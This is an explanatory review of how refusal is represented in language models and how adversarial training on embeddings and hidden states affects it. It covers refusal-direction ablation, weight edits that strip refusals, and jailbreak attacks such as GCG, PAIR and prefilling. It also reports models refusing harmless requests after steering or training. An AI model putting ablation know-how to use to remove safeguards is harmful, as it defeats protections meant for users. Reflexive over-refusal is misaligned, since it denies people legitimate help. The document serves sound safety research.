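# How adversarial training on embeddings and hidden states changes refusal in language models

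## Refusal directions and how they are measured

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests. A model asked how to build a bomb, for example, is meant to decline, usually with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Users can sometimes get around this training by rewording a request, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can interfere directly with the computation that produces a refusal.

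Developers have tried to make refusal more robust with adversarial training, in which a model learns to keep refusing while an adversary perturbs its inputs or internal states. The effect of this training on the model's internal states is harder to see than its effect on the model's replies. To measure the internal signal behind refusal, many researchers use the method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

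### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result at one token position. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the running total:

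x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each component only adds to the vector, researchers can study or alter one component's contribution at a time, as Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) do in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*.

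A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that moving a hidden state along one of them makes the model's text more cheerful, for example, or more French. A refusal direction would be one that controls whether the model refuses.

The measurement also depends on the token position at which researchers read the hidden state. Chat models wrap each request in a template that puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. These tokens have no content of their own, but the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them. Arditi and colleagues read the hidden state at these tokens.

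### The difference of means

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is simple to compute. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtract:

refusal vector = (mean on harmful prompts) − (mean on harmless prompts)

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (5, 5) and a harmless mean of (2, 1). The refusal vector would be the difference between them, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

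Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate vector at every layer and every template position after the request. They tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the vector whose removal lowered refusal the most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to induce refusal, removing it had to leave the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition rules out vectors whose removal merely stops the model from producing the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which later work also uses, they selected the vector at the last token position and layer 14 of 32.

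So the chosen vector depends partly on how the search is done. Arditi and colleagues say that their method relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one, and present their result as proof that such a direction exists. A poor result with a refusal vector may therefore come from a poor estimate of the direction, in which case it is little evidence about the model.

### Removing the direction, and adding it

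Directional ablation deletes the part of a hidden state that lies along the chosen direction. For a hidden state x and a unit vector r, the formula is

x' = x − r(r·x)

where r·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Take the harmful mean from the example, x = (5, 5), with r = (0.6, 0.8):

- r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- r(r·x) = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)
- x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

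The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The same steps also turn the harmless mean (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). After the direction is removed, harmful and harmless prompts therefore have the same mean activation at that layer and position.

Ablating a vector that points in the wrong direction removes much less of the difference between the two means. Ablating (1, 0) instead of r, for example, moves the means to (0, 5) and (0, 1), so the distance between them only falls from 5 to 4. If a model still refuses after an ablation, the vector may have been wrong.

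In their experiments, Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and token position. The opposite intervention, activation addition, adds the full refusal vector only at the layer it came from. In the example, this moves the harmless mean from (2, 1) to the harmful mean, (5, 5).

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers. On 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models begin to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

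Ablation can also be done by permanently editing the weights, with an identical effect. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. For Qwen 7B the rate was 79.2%, against 7.0% for the unedited model. For Llama 2 7B it was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, which tells it to be safe, and 79.9% without that prompt. The rate for the unedited Llama 2 7B was 0.0%. For the edited 70-billion-parameter version, the rate was 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it.

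Changing only the system prompt changed Llama 2 7B's result by more than 57 percentage points, so studies that prompt the model differently cannot pool their refusal rates. The edit lowered scores on most general benchmarks by less than one percentage point on average. The main exception was TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that touches on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where scores fell consistently.

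Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and separately used a classifier to label whether the reply was unsafe. The two measures can give conflicting results. One model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. Another, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, neither refused nor complied, and explained that the Earth is round. A refusal rate and an attack success rate from the same experiment therefore need not add up to 100%.

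### How concentrated the signal is

Averaging the differences across prompts hides how much they vary. Two models can have the same mean even if one shifts every harmful prompt the same way and the other shifts each prompt differently. To tell these cases apart, researchers stack the differences into a matrix, with one row per prompt, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD).

SVD finds the direction along which the rows have the most squared length in total. It then finds a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each direction comes with a singular value σ, and σ² is the total squared length along that direction. Two summary numbers follow:

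- explained-variance share of the first direction = σ₁² ÷ (sum of all σ²)
- stable rank = (sum of all σ²) ÷ σ₁²

For a given matrix, the stable rank is the reciprocal of the first direction's share of the total. If the first direction accounts for half of the total, the stable rank is 2. A stable rank near 1 means that one direction accounts for nearly all of the total.

In a small example, matrix A has rows (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and matrix B has rows (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their singular directions are the two axes, so the sums are easy to check.

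| | σ₁² | σ₂² | First share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 64/68 = 94% | 1.06 |
| Matrix B | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 64/100 = 64% | 1.56 |

A and B have the same mean row, (4, 0), and therefore the same refusal vector. Ablating that vector removes 94% of A's squared size but only 64% of B's. SVD describes only geometry, so it cannot show whether the remaining 36% of B is related to refusal behaviour.

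The shares of variance have the meaning given above only if the mean is not subtracted first, as it would be in ordinary statistics. Subtracting the mean from matrix B would change its rows to (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the leading direction would then be perpendicular to the refusal vector.

Studies also build the rows in different ways. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between paired harmful and harmless prompts and reports explained-variance shares. The harmful prompts include a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and the harmless prompts include a request for tips on staying healthy. A difference between two such prompts reflects their topics as well as their harmfulness. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) subtracts the harmless average from each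 harmful prompt, keeps the mean of the resulting rows, and reports stable rank. Only the harmful prompts vary between rows in this second study, so converting a share from the first study into a stable rank does not make the results comparable.

Labunets measured stable ranks of about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 prompts in OLMo-2 1B, far below the maximum of 60, so the refusal signal in that model lies close to a few directions. Across groups of prompts, ablating a single vector had less effect when the stable rank was higher. The same pattern appeared when Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals that began with more varied words. These results support the intuition that a model is more vulnerable when its refusal signal is more concentrated, but they show only an association in one small model.

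"Concentrated" is also used to mean that relatively few model components produce the refusal signal. Siu and colleagues studied which attention and MLP components write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In four models, intervening on 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer kept 88% to 101% of the full effect. The number of components that write a signal doesn't determine how many directions it spreads over, so this result and stable rank measure different things.

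### More than one direction

The single-direction account has needed correction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts while behaving normally on harmless ones.

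They then looked for cones, which are regions where every direction does this. Given orthogonal basis vectors b₁ to bₙ, the cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

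The directions in a cone might still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means vector and found that this weakened the expression of the difference-of-means vector in later layers. Because the layers are nonlinear, a change along one direction can affect another in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the hidden states' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

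Several directions passed. Each removed refusal more often than a random vector did, though directions found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added to the ablation, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-of-means vector. Ablating several difference-of-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, so the search may have missed mechanisms that would show up with other targets.

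The choice of prompts also changes the vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, crime, requests for professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. Two of these vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them to the hidden states had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of vector mostly affected the wording of the refusal.

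Ablating a single-category vector turned between 0% and 73.5% of refusals into non-refusals on a mixed pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, depending on the vector and the model. Ablating a vector computed from prompts of all 11 kinds turned 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core. This matters for comparing models, because a vector computed from a narrow set of prompts can look weak in a model whose refusal a broader vector would remove.

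Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can extract a refusal direction at more than one point. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts one vector at the end of the instruction and another at the end of the chain of thought, and finds that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model normally refuses the harmful prompts in these experiments and answers the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

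Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they were closer to those of other accepted requests. The hidden states mainly reflect harmfulness at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

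Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which they should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

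One reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post on the same work, objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The reply conceded that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may do little more than make the model produce words of refusal, which is a narrower role than controlling a decision.

Readings along the harmfulness direction should also be interpreted with care. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the instruction's last token explained these readings in 71 of 75 training runs. If one set of prompts ends in full stops and the other in question marks, that difference could produce much the same signal as a difference in harmfulness.

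The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals matters for adversarial training because the two can change separately. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) proposes a form of fine-tuning that couples the two signals.

### Three tests for the effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training could change the refusal signal in three ways, and each calls for its own measurement on the model before and after training.

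The refusal signal has become more concentrated if the top one or two singular directions account for a larger share of the difference matrix after training, or if the matrix's stable rank falls. The measurements before and after training must use the same prompts, layer, token position and method of building the rows. Because this comparison involves no intervention on the model, it cannot show by itself whether refusal has become easier or harder to remove.

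Refusal has become more resistant to ablation if more of it remains afterward. The natural measure is the refusal rate after ablating a refusal vector computed from the model after the extra training. Interpreting that rate requires the rate without ablation, since a model that refused more often to begin with can show a larger drop. It also requires a coherence check, since nonsense is neither refusal nor compliance. Small differences in refusal rate are weak evidence, because the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 test prompts and a rate near 50%, and still about 2 with 520 prompts.

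The refusal signal has relocated if ablating the original vector, computed before the extra training, no longer removes refusal but ablating a newly computed one does. Researchers have to ablate both vectors in the trained model and compare the results, because the angle between the vectors is not enough to show whether the signal has moved. Joad and colleagues found vectors well apart in angle that steered refusal almost identically, and Wollschläger and colleagues found vectors at right angles that interfered with each other.

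| Original vector removes refusal | Own vector removes refusal | Most direct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The signal is still within reach of the old vector |
| No | Yes | Relocation |
| No | No | Resistance to single-vector ablation, or two poor estimates |
| Yes | No | The own vector is a poor estimate |

A vector from a related model can remove refusal where the model's own vector fails, as in the bottom row. The model's own vector is only an estimate, made from one set of prompts at one layer and position, and the related model's vector can be closer to the direction that matters for refusal.

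## Adversarial training on embeddings and hidden states

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. They slightly change the pixels of a training image in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier to label the changed image correctly. For language models, they change token embeddings or hidden states instead of pixels.

### The min-max objective

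The training problem has one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x, y, δ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for the desired reply. The perturbation δ is a vector that the training procedure adds to the model's embeddings or hidden states, and ‖δ‖ is its length, or norm. The loss L grows as the desired reply becomes less likely. The inner part, called the "adversary", searches for the most damaging perturbation with norm at most ε, the norm budget. The outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation.

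The place where δ enters distinguishes embedding training from latent training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part f, which turns the input into hidden states, and a second part g, which turns hidden states into output:

- perturbing the input: g(f(x + δ))
- perturbing a hidden state: g(f(x) + δ)

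Perturbing a hidden state can produce one that no prompt could. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger by perturbing hidden states. Training could then fix the failure before anyone finds text that triggers it. Abbas and colleagues give much the same reason for perturbing inner layers.

### One training step

For a single harmful prompt, a training step usually runs as follows:

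1. Run the model on the prompt and choose a starting value for δ, such as zero.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each entry of δ would affect the adversary's goal, and move δ a short way in the helpful direction.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the projection step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss on the desired reply, and update the weights to reduce it.

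Steps 1 to 4 are known as projected gradient descent. Some methods use only the sign of each gradient entry. For example, suppose a token's embedding has two dimensions, ε is 0.5, and the perturbation so far is (0.2, 0.4). If both signs are positive and the step size is 0.4, the perturbation moves to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projection halves it to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, within the budget.

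Most methods also include unperturbed ordinary requests in each batch and train the model to answer them normally. Otherwise, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

### Why the perturbations are continuous

Real attackers type text, but these methods perturb embeddings and hidden states because gradient steps need a continuous space. An embedding can move by 0.01 in some direction, but there is no token 0.01 of the way from "cat" to "dog". Attacks on text have to search through combinations of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the attack.

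In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compared the computation needed to train on adversarial tokens and on perturbed embeddings. R2D2, an earlier method that uses adversarial tokens, needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one adversarial example, while ten gradient steps on embeddings need 20 passes. On one GPU, a single weight update for a batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding perturbations.

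The saving is only useful if a model that withstands perturbed embeddings also withstands adversarial text, which the objective does not guarantee.

### Embedding training: CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two methods, CAT and CAPO. Both use targeted perturbations. For each harmful prompt x, the data contain a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ, and the inner loop looks for the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely. CAT (continuous adversarial training) then updates the weights to minimise three terms:

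- toward loss: −log P(y | x + δ)
- away loss: +log P(ŷ | x + δ)
- utility loss: −log P(reply | request), on ordinary requests without a perturbation

The toward term makes the safe reply more likely, and the away term makes the harmful reply ŷ less likely. Each has weight 0.5, and the utility term has weight 1. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The away term has no lower bound and can keep falling as ŷ becomes less likely. In early trials it tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut off the toward and away terms at set values.

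CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) needs no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model P with the original model P₀ through the quantity

h = log [P(y | x + δ) / P₀(y | x)] − log [P(ŷ | x + δ) / P₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the setting for Gemma, the target for h is 2. The ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful reply's should then be e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. Overshooting the target raises the loss too, which helps to keep the trained model close to the original. The original model sees the prompt without the perturbation, since training became unstable otherwise.

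In both methods, every token in the prompt gets its own perturbation. The norm budget is a fraction of the average norm of the model's token embeddings: 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the article's main text gives 0.1, but its list of CAT settings gives 0.3. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

The table shows some of the results from 2024, in percent. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. The PAIR attack uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

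| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 40 | 69.4 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 40 | 67.3 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 90 | 54.3 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 100 |

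The attack results come from only 40 harmful prompts, so each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate. But the drops in GCG success are too large to be noise. Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to adversarial text, although against PAIR, CAT gave Mistral very little protection and Phi-3-mini none.

A control experiment suggests that the perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG success fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one prompt. With perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only about four models, which weakens this evidence.

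The training also made models refuse some harmless requests. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", written in the same style as the harmful training prompts. In informal chats with their own models and the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the models tended to refuse both harmful and harmless requests when they were phrased as commands, but answered polite versions of the same requests. The models had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased.

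### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues perturb hidden states, and their inner loop has no particular harmful reply in view. It simply raises the loss on the desired text:

min over θ of the sum over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In Llama 2 7B, they added the perturbation to the residual stream at layer 4 of 32, which they chose after trying several layers. They found that perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the inputs to the attention calculation. After each attack, they clipped the hidden state to keep every entry within the range seen in the current batch. Clipping makes the model less likely to train on hidden states far from any it would normally have.

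Casper and colleagues tested whether the model would lose bad behaviour it had already learned. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight trojans, which are trigger words that produce a nonsense reply. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples in three ways: with latent perturbations, embedding perturbations, and random latent perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones.

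On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless replies, adversarial training on hidden states (latent training) gave a better trade-off between forgetting harmful text and keeping harmless text than embedding training did. On an Anthropic dataset, the two methods were about equal, probably because the good and bad examples were so similar. At removing trojans, latent training did better on the Anthropic data and embedding training did better on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were identical. In some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched.

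Casper and colleagues measured loss on held-out text rather than refusal rate, and did not test jailbreaks. They perturb hidden states during training to prepare the model for unexpected inputs, and say they are not trying to defend against an attacker who can change hidden states. Directional ablation directly changes hidden states, so if it works on a model trained this way, the training has not failed at its purpose.

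### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, brought the targeted approach to hidden states. Their data pair each harmful prompt with a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The adversary and the model have opposite losses:

- attack loss: −log P(r | δ) − log(1 − P(c | δ))
- defence loss: −log P(c | δ) − log(1 − P(r | δ))

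The inner loop adjusts δ to reduce the attack loss, which makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. The outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce the defence loss. A further loss term covers ordinary requests, with no perturbation. For Llama 2 7B, this term trains the model on good replies from a chat dataset. For Llama 3 8B, it penalises any change from the original model's predictions, an approach that generally preserved capabilities better.

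In the refusal experiments, the adversary perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 simultaneously. Each layer has its own limit on the norm of the perturbation, which Sheshadri and colleagues chose by trying several values. The adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the adversary and the model are optimized for different replies.

These experiments added both embedding and latent perturbations to ordinary refusal training, and did not use latent training on its own. Prefilling means starting the model's reply for it, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. The attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were as follows:

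| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Ordinary refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The full method further lowered the success rate of every attack, and it lowered the MMLU score by about two points. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, so the method did not make it refuse more in general.

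We can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the latent perturbations, because there is no version of Llama 3 trained with embedding perturbations alone. For Llama 2, which has such a version, embedding perturbations alone reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and of PAIR attacks from 17.7% to 3.0%. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness, but these rates were already so low that there was little room for improvement.

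These figures depend heavily on the judge. The table uses StrongReject, an automated judge designed to avoid false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the HarmBench judge instead, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54.0%, not 8.9%. The methods' relative results were much the same under both judges, but success rates from studies with different judges are not comparable.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted version on Llama 3, in which the adversary only made the refusal less likely. This version hurt general performance less than the targeted one. The resulting model was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, and much less robust against prefilling and GCG. Suppressing a refusal therefore differs from eliciting a specific harmful reply, and training against one only partly protects against the other.

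The researchers hoped that latent training would remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour, and they say their results support this idea without confirming it. Their experiments on unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge, give some reason for doubt. After unlearning, they retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the erased material. This restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models without latent training and 59.9% in models with it. Latent training therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but left most of it in the model.

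### Why embedding perturbations protect against text

For two years, only experiments supported the claim that adversarial training on embeddings protects against adversarial text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation, using a much simpler model than a real transformer.

The model has one attention layer with no nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, followed by one unsolved example whose answer it must predict. In training, an adversary perturbs the embeddings of the solved examples by up to ε. In testing, a different adversary changes the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding step. The test is meant to resemble a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a request.

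Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (sum of all σᵢ⁴) ÷ (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which turns inputs into embeddings, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Because ε is in the denominator, a larger perturbation of the embeddings in training gives a lower limit on the error from attacks on the input.

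Leaving aside the first factor, if an embedding matrix has singular values 3 and 1 and ε = 1, the fraction is (81 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 41. Raising ε to 2 lowers it to 82 ÷ 17, or about 4.8. Keeping ε at 1 but changing both singular values to 2 lowers it to 32 ÷ 17, or about 1.9. So the limit also improves when the singular values are neither very large nor very small.

This explanation of the mechanism is plausible, but it does not prove that chat models work this way. The result gives only an upper bound on the error, and the true error could behave differently below that bound. The singular values come from the trained matrix, so changing ε could change them too. The model analyzed also predicts numbers, and nothing in it corresponds to a refusal.

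Fu and Wang used the second observation to design ER-CAT (embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training). It adds a term to the CAT loss that penalises differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix:

ER-CAT loss = CAT loss + β × (sum of all (σᵢ − mean σ)²)

They tested it on six models with a norm budget of 0.05. The table gives GCG success rates and the win rate, which is how often a judge model rated the reply above one from an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

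| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
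| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

On Vicuna, ER-CAT preserved far more of the model's quality than CAT did but was slightly less robust. On Llama 2 and Qwen, it was more robust but had slightly lower quality. On Llama 3.1, its win rate was 16 points lower than CAT's, while its robustness against GCG was one point higher. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new term, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the singular values.

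The win rates also suggest that the earlier studies understated how much this training harms the model. CAT lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than four points in the 2024 results, but here it lowered a later Mistral 7B's win rate by 75 points. The two experiments used different settings, but they show that a multiple-choice score can stay high while the quality of written replies falls sharply.

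### Weighting the examples and placing the perturbation

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful examples, so a few prompts on which the model fails badly can get lost among many easy ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called WARDEN. It leaves the inner loop alone and replaces the average with

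λη + (λ + κ) × log(mean of exp(loss ÷ (λ + κ)))

where η limits how far the weighting can move away from equal weights, κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and λ adjusts during training. The effect is to weight each example in proportion to exp(loss ÷ (λ + κ)). Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. If λ + κ is 10, the hard example gets about 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. If λ + κ is 2, it gets about 48%.

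Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 40 HarmBench prompts and four types of attack. Adding it to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral 7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr 7B. The rate fell less where the original method had already made it low, as with CAT on Mistral, where it fell from 10.0% to 5.6%. One version of WARDEN with CAT lowered the rate on Llama 3 8B to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests.

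Another choice is where in the prompt to place the perturbation. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested different positions while looking for a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model that reads it. They inserted ten new, trainable embeddings into the injected text instead of perturbing existing ones. They tried scattering the new embeddings at random, grouping them between sentences, and putting them at the end, with five or ten gradient steps in each case.

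Attacks succeeded more often against all six versions of Llama 3.1 8B (2.2% to 7.0%) than against a model trained on fixed text attacks (1.8%). Ten steps made the model more secure than five at every position, but sometimes made it much less capable. With the embeddings between sentences, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 45.2% with five steps to 25.9% with ten.

The test behind this apparently poor result for embedding training favoured the comparison model. Chen and colleagues tested the embedding versions only on fixed attacks, which the comparison model had trained on. Attacks adapted to the comparison model succeeded 85% to 95% of the time, but they report no such figures for the embedding versions. Prompt injection also differs from refusal, because the model should ignore an injected instruction and carry on with the user's task.

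### What the objectives leave open

Nearly every term in these losses depends only on the probabilities of replies. The exception is the extra term in ER-CAT, which depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix for the whole vocabulary. A different set of singular values, those of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, measures how concentrated refusal is. No term in any of the methods rewards a model for spreading refusal over many directions or for keeping it in one.

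This training can leave a model free to arrange its hidden states in different ways. Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), and a model refuses whenever either entry is above 1. In model A, every harmful prompt sits at (3, 0). In model B, half of them sit at (3, 0) and the other half at (0, 3). With a norm budget of 1.5, the adversary can lower the large entry only to 1.5, so both models still refuse every harmful prompt and training does not favor either one.

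In model A, the refusal vector points along the first axis, and ablating it moves every harmful prompt to (0, 0), where the model complies. In model B, the refusal vector points along the diagonal, and ablating it moves the harmful prompts to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), where the model still refuses. The stable rank is 1 for model A and 2 for model B.

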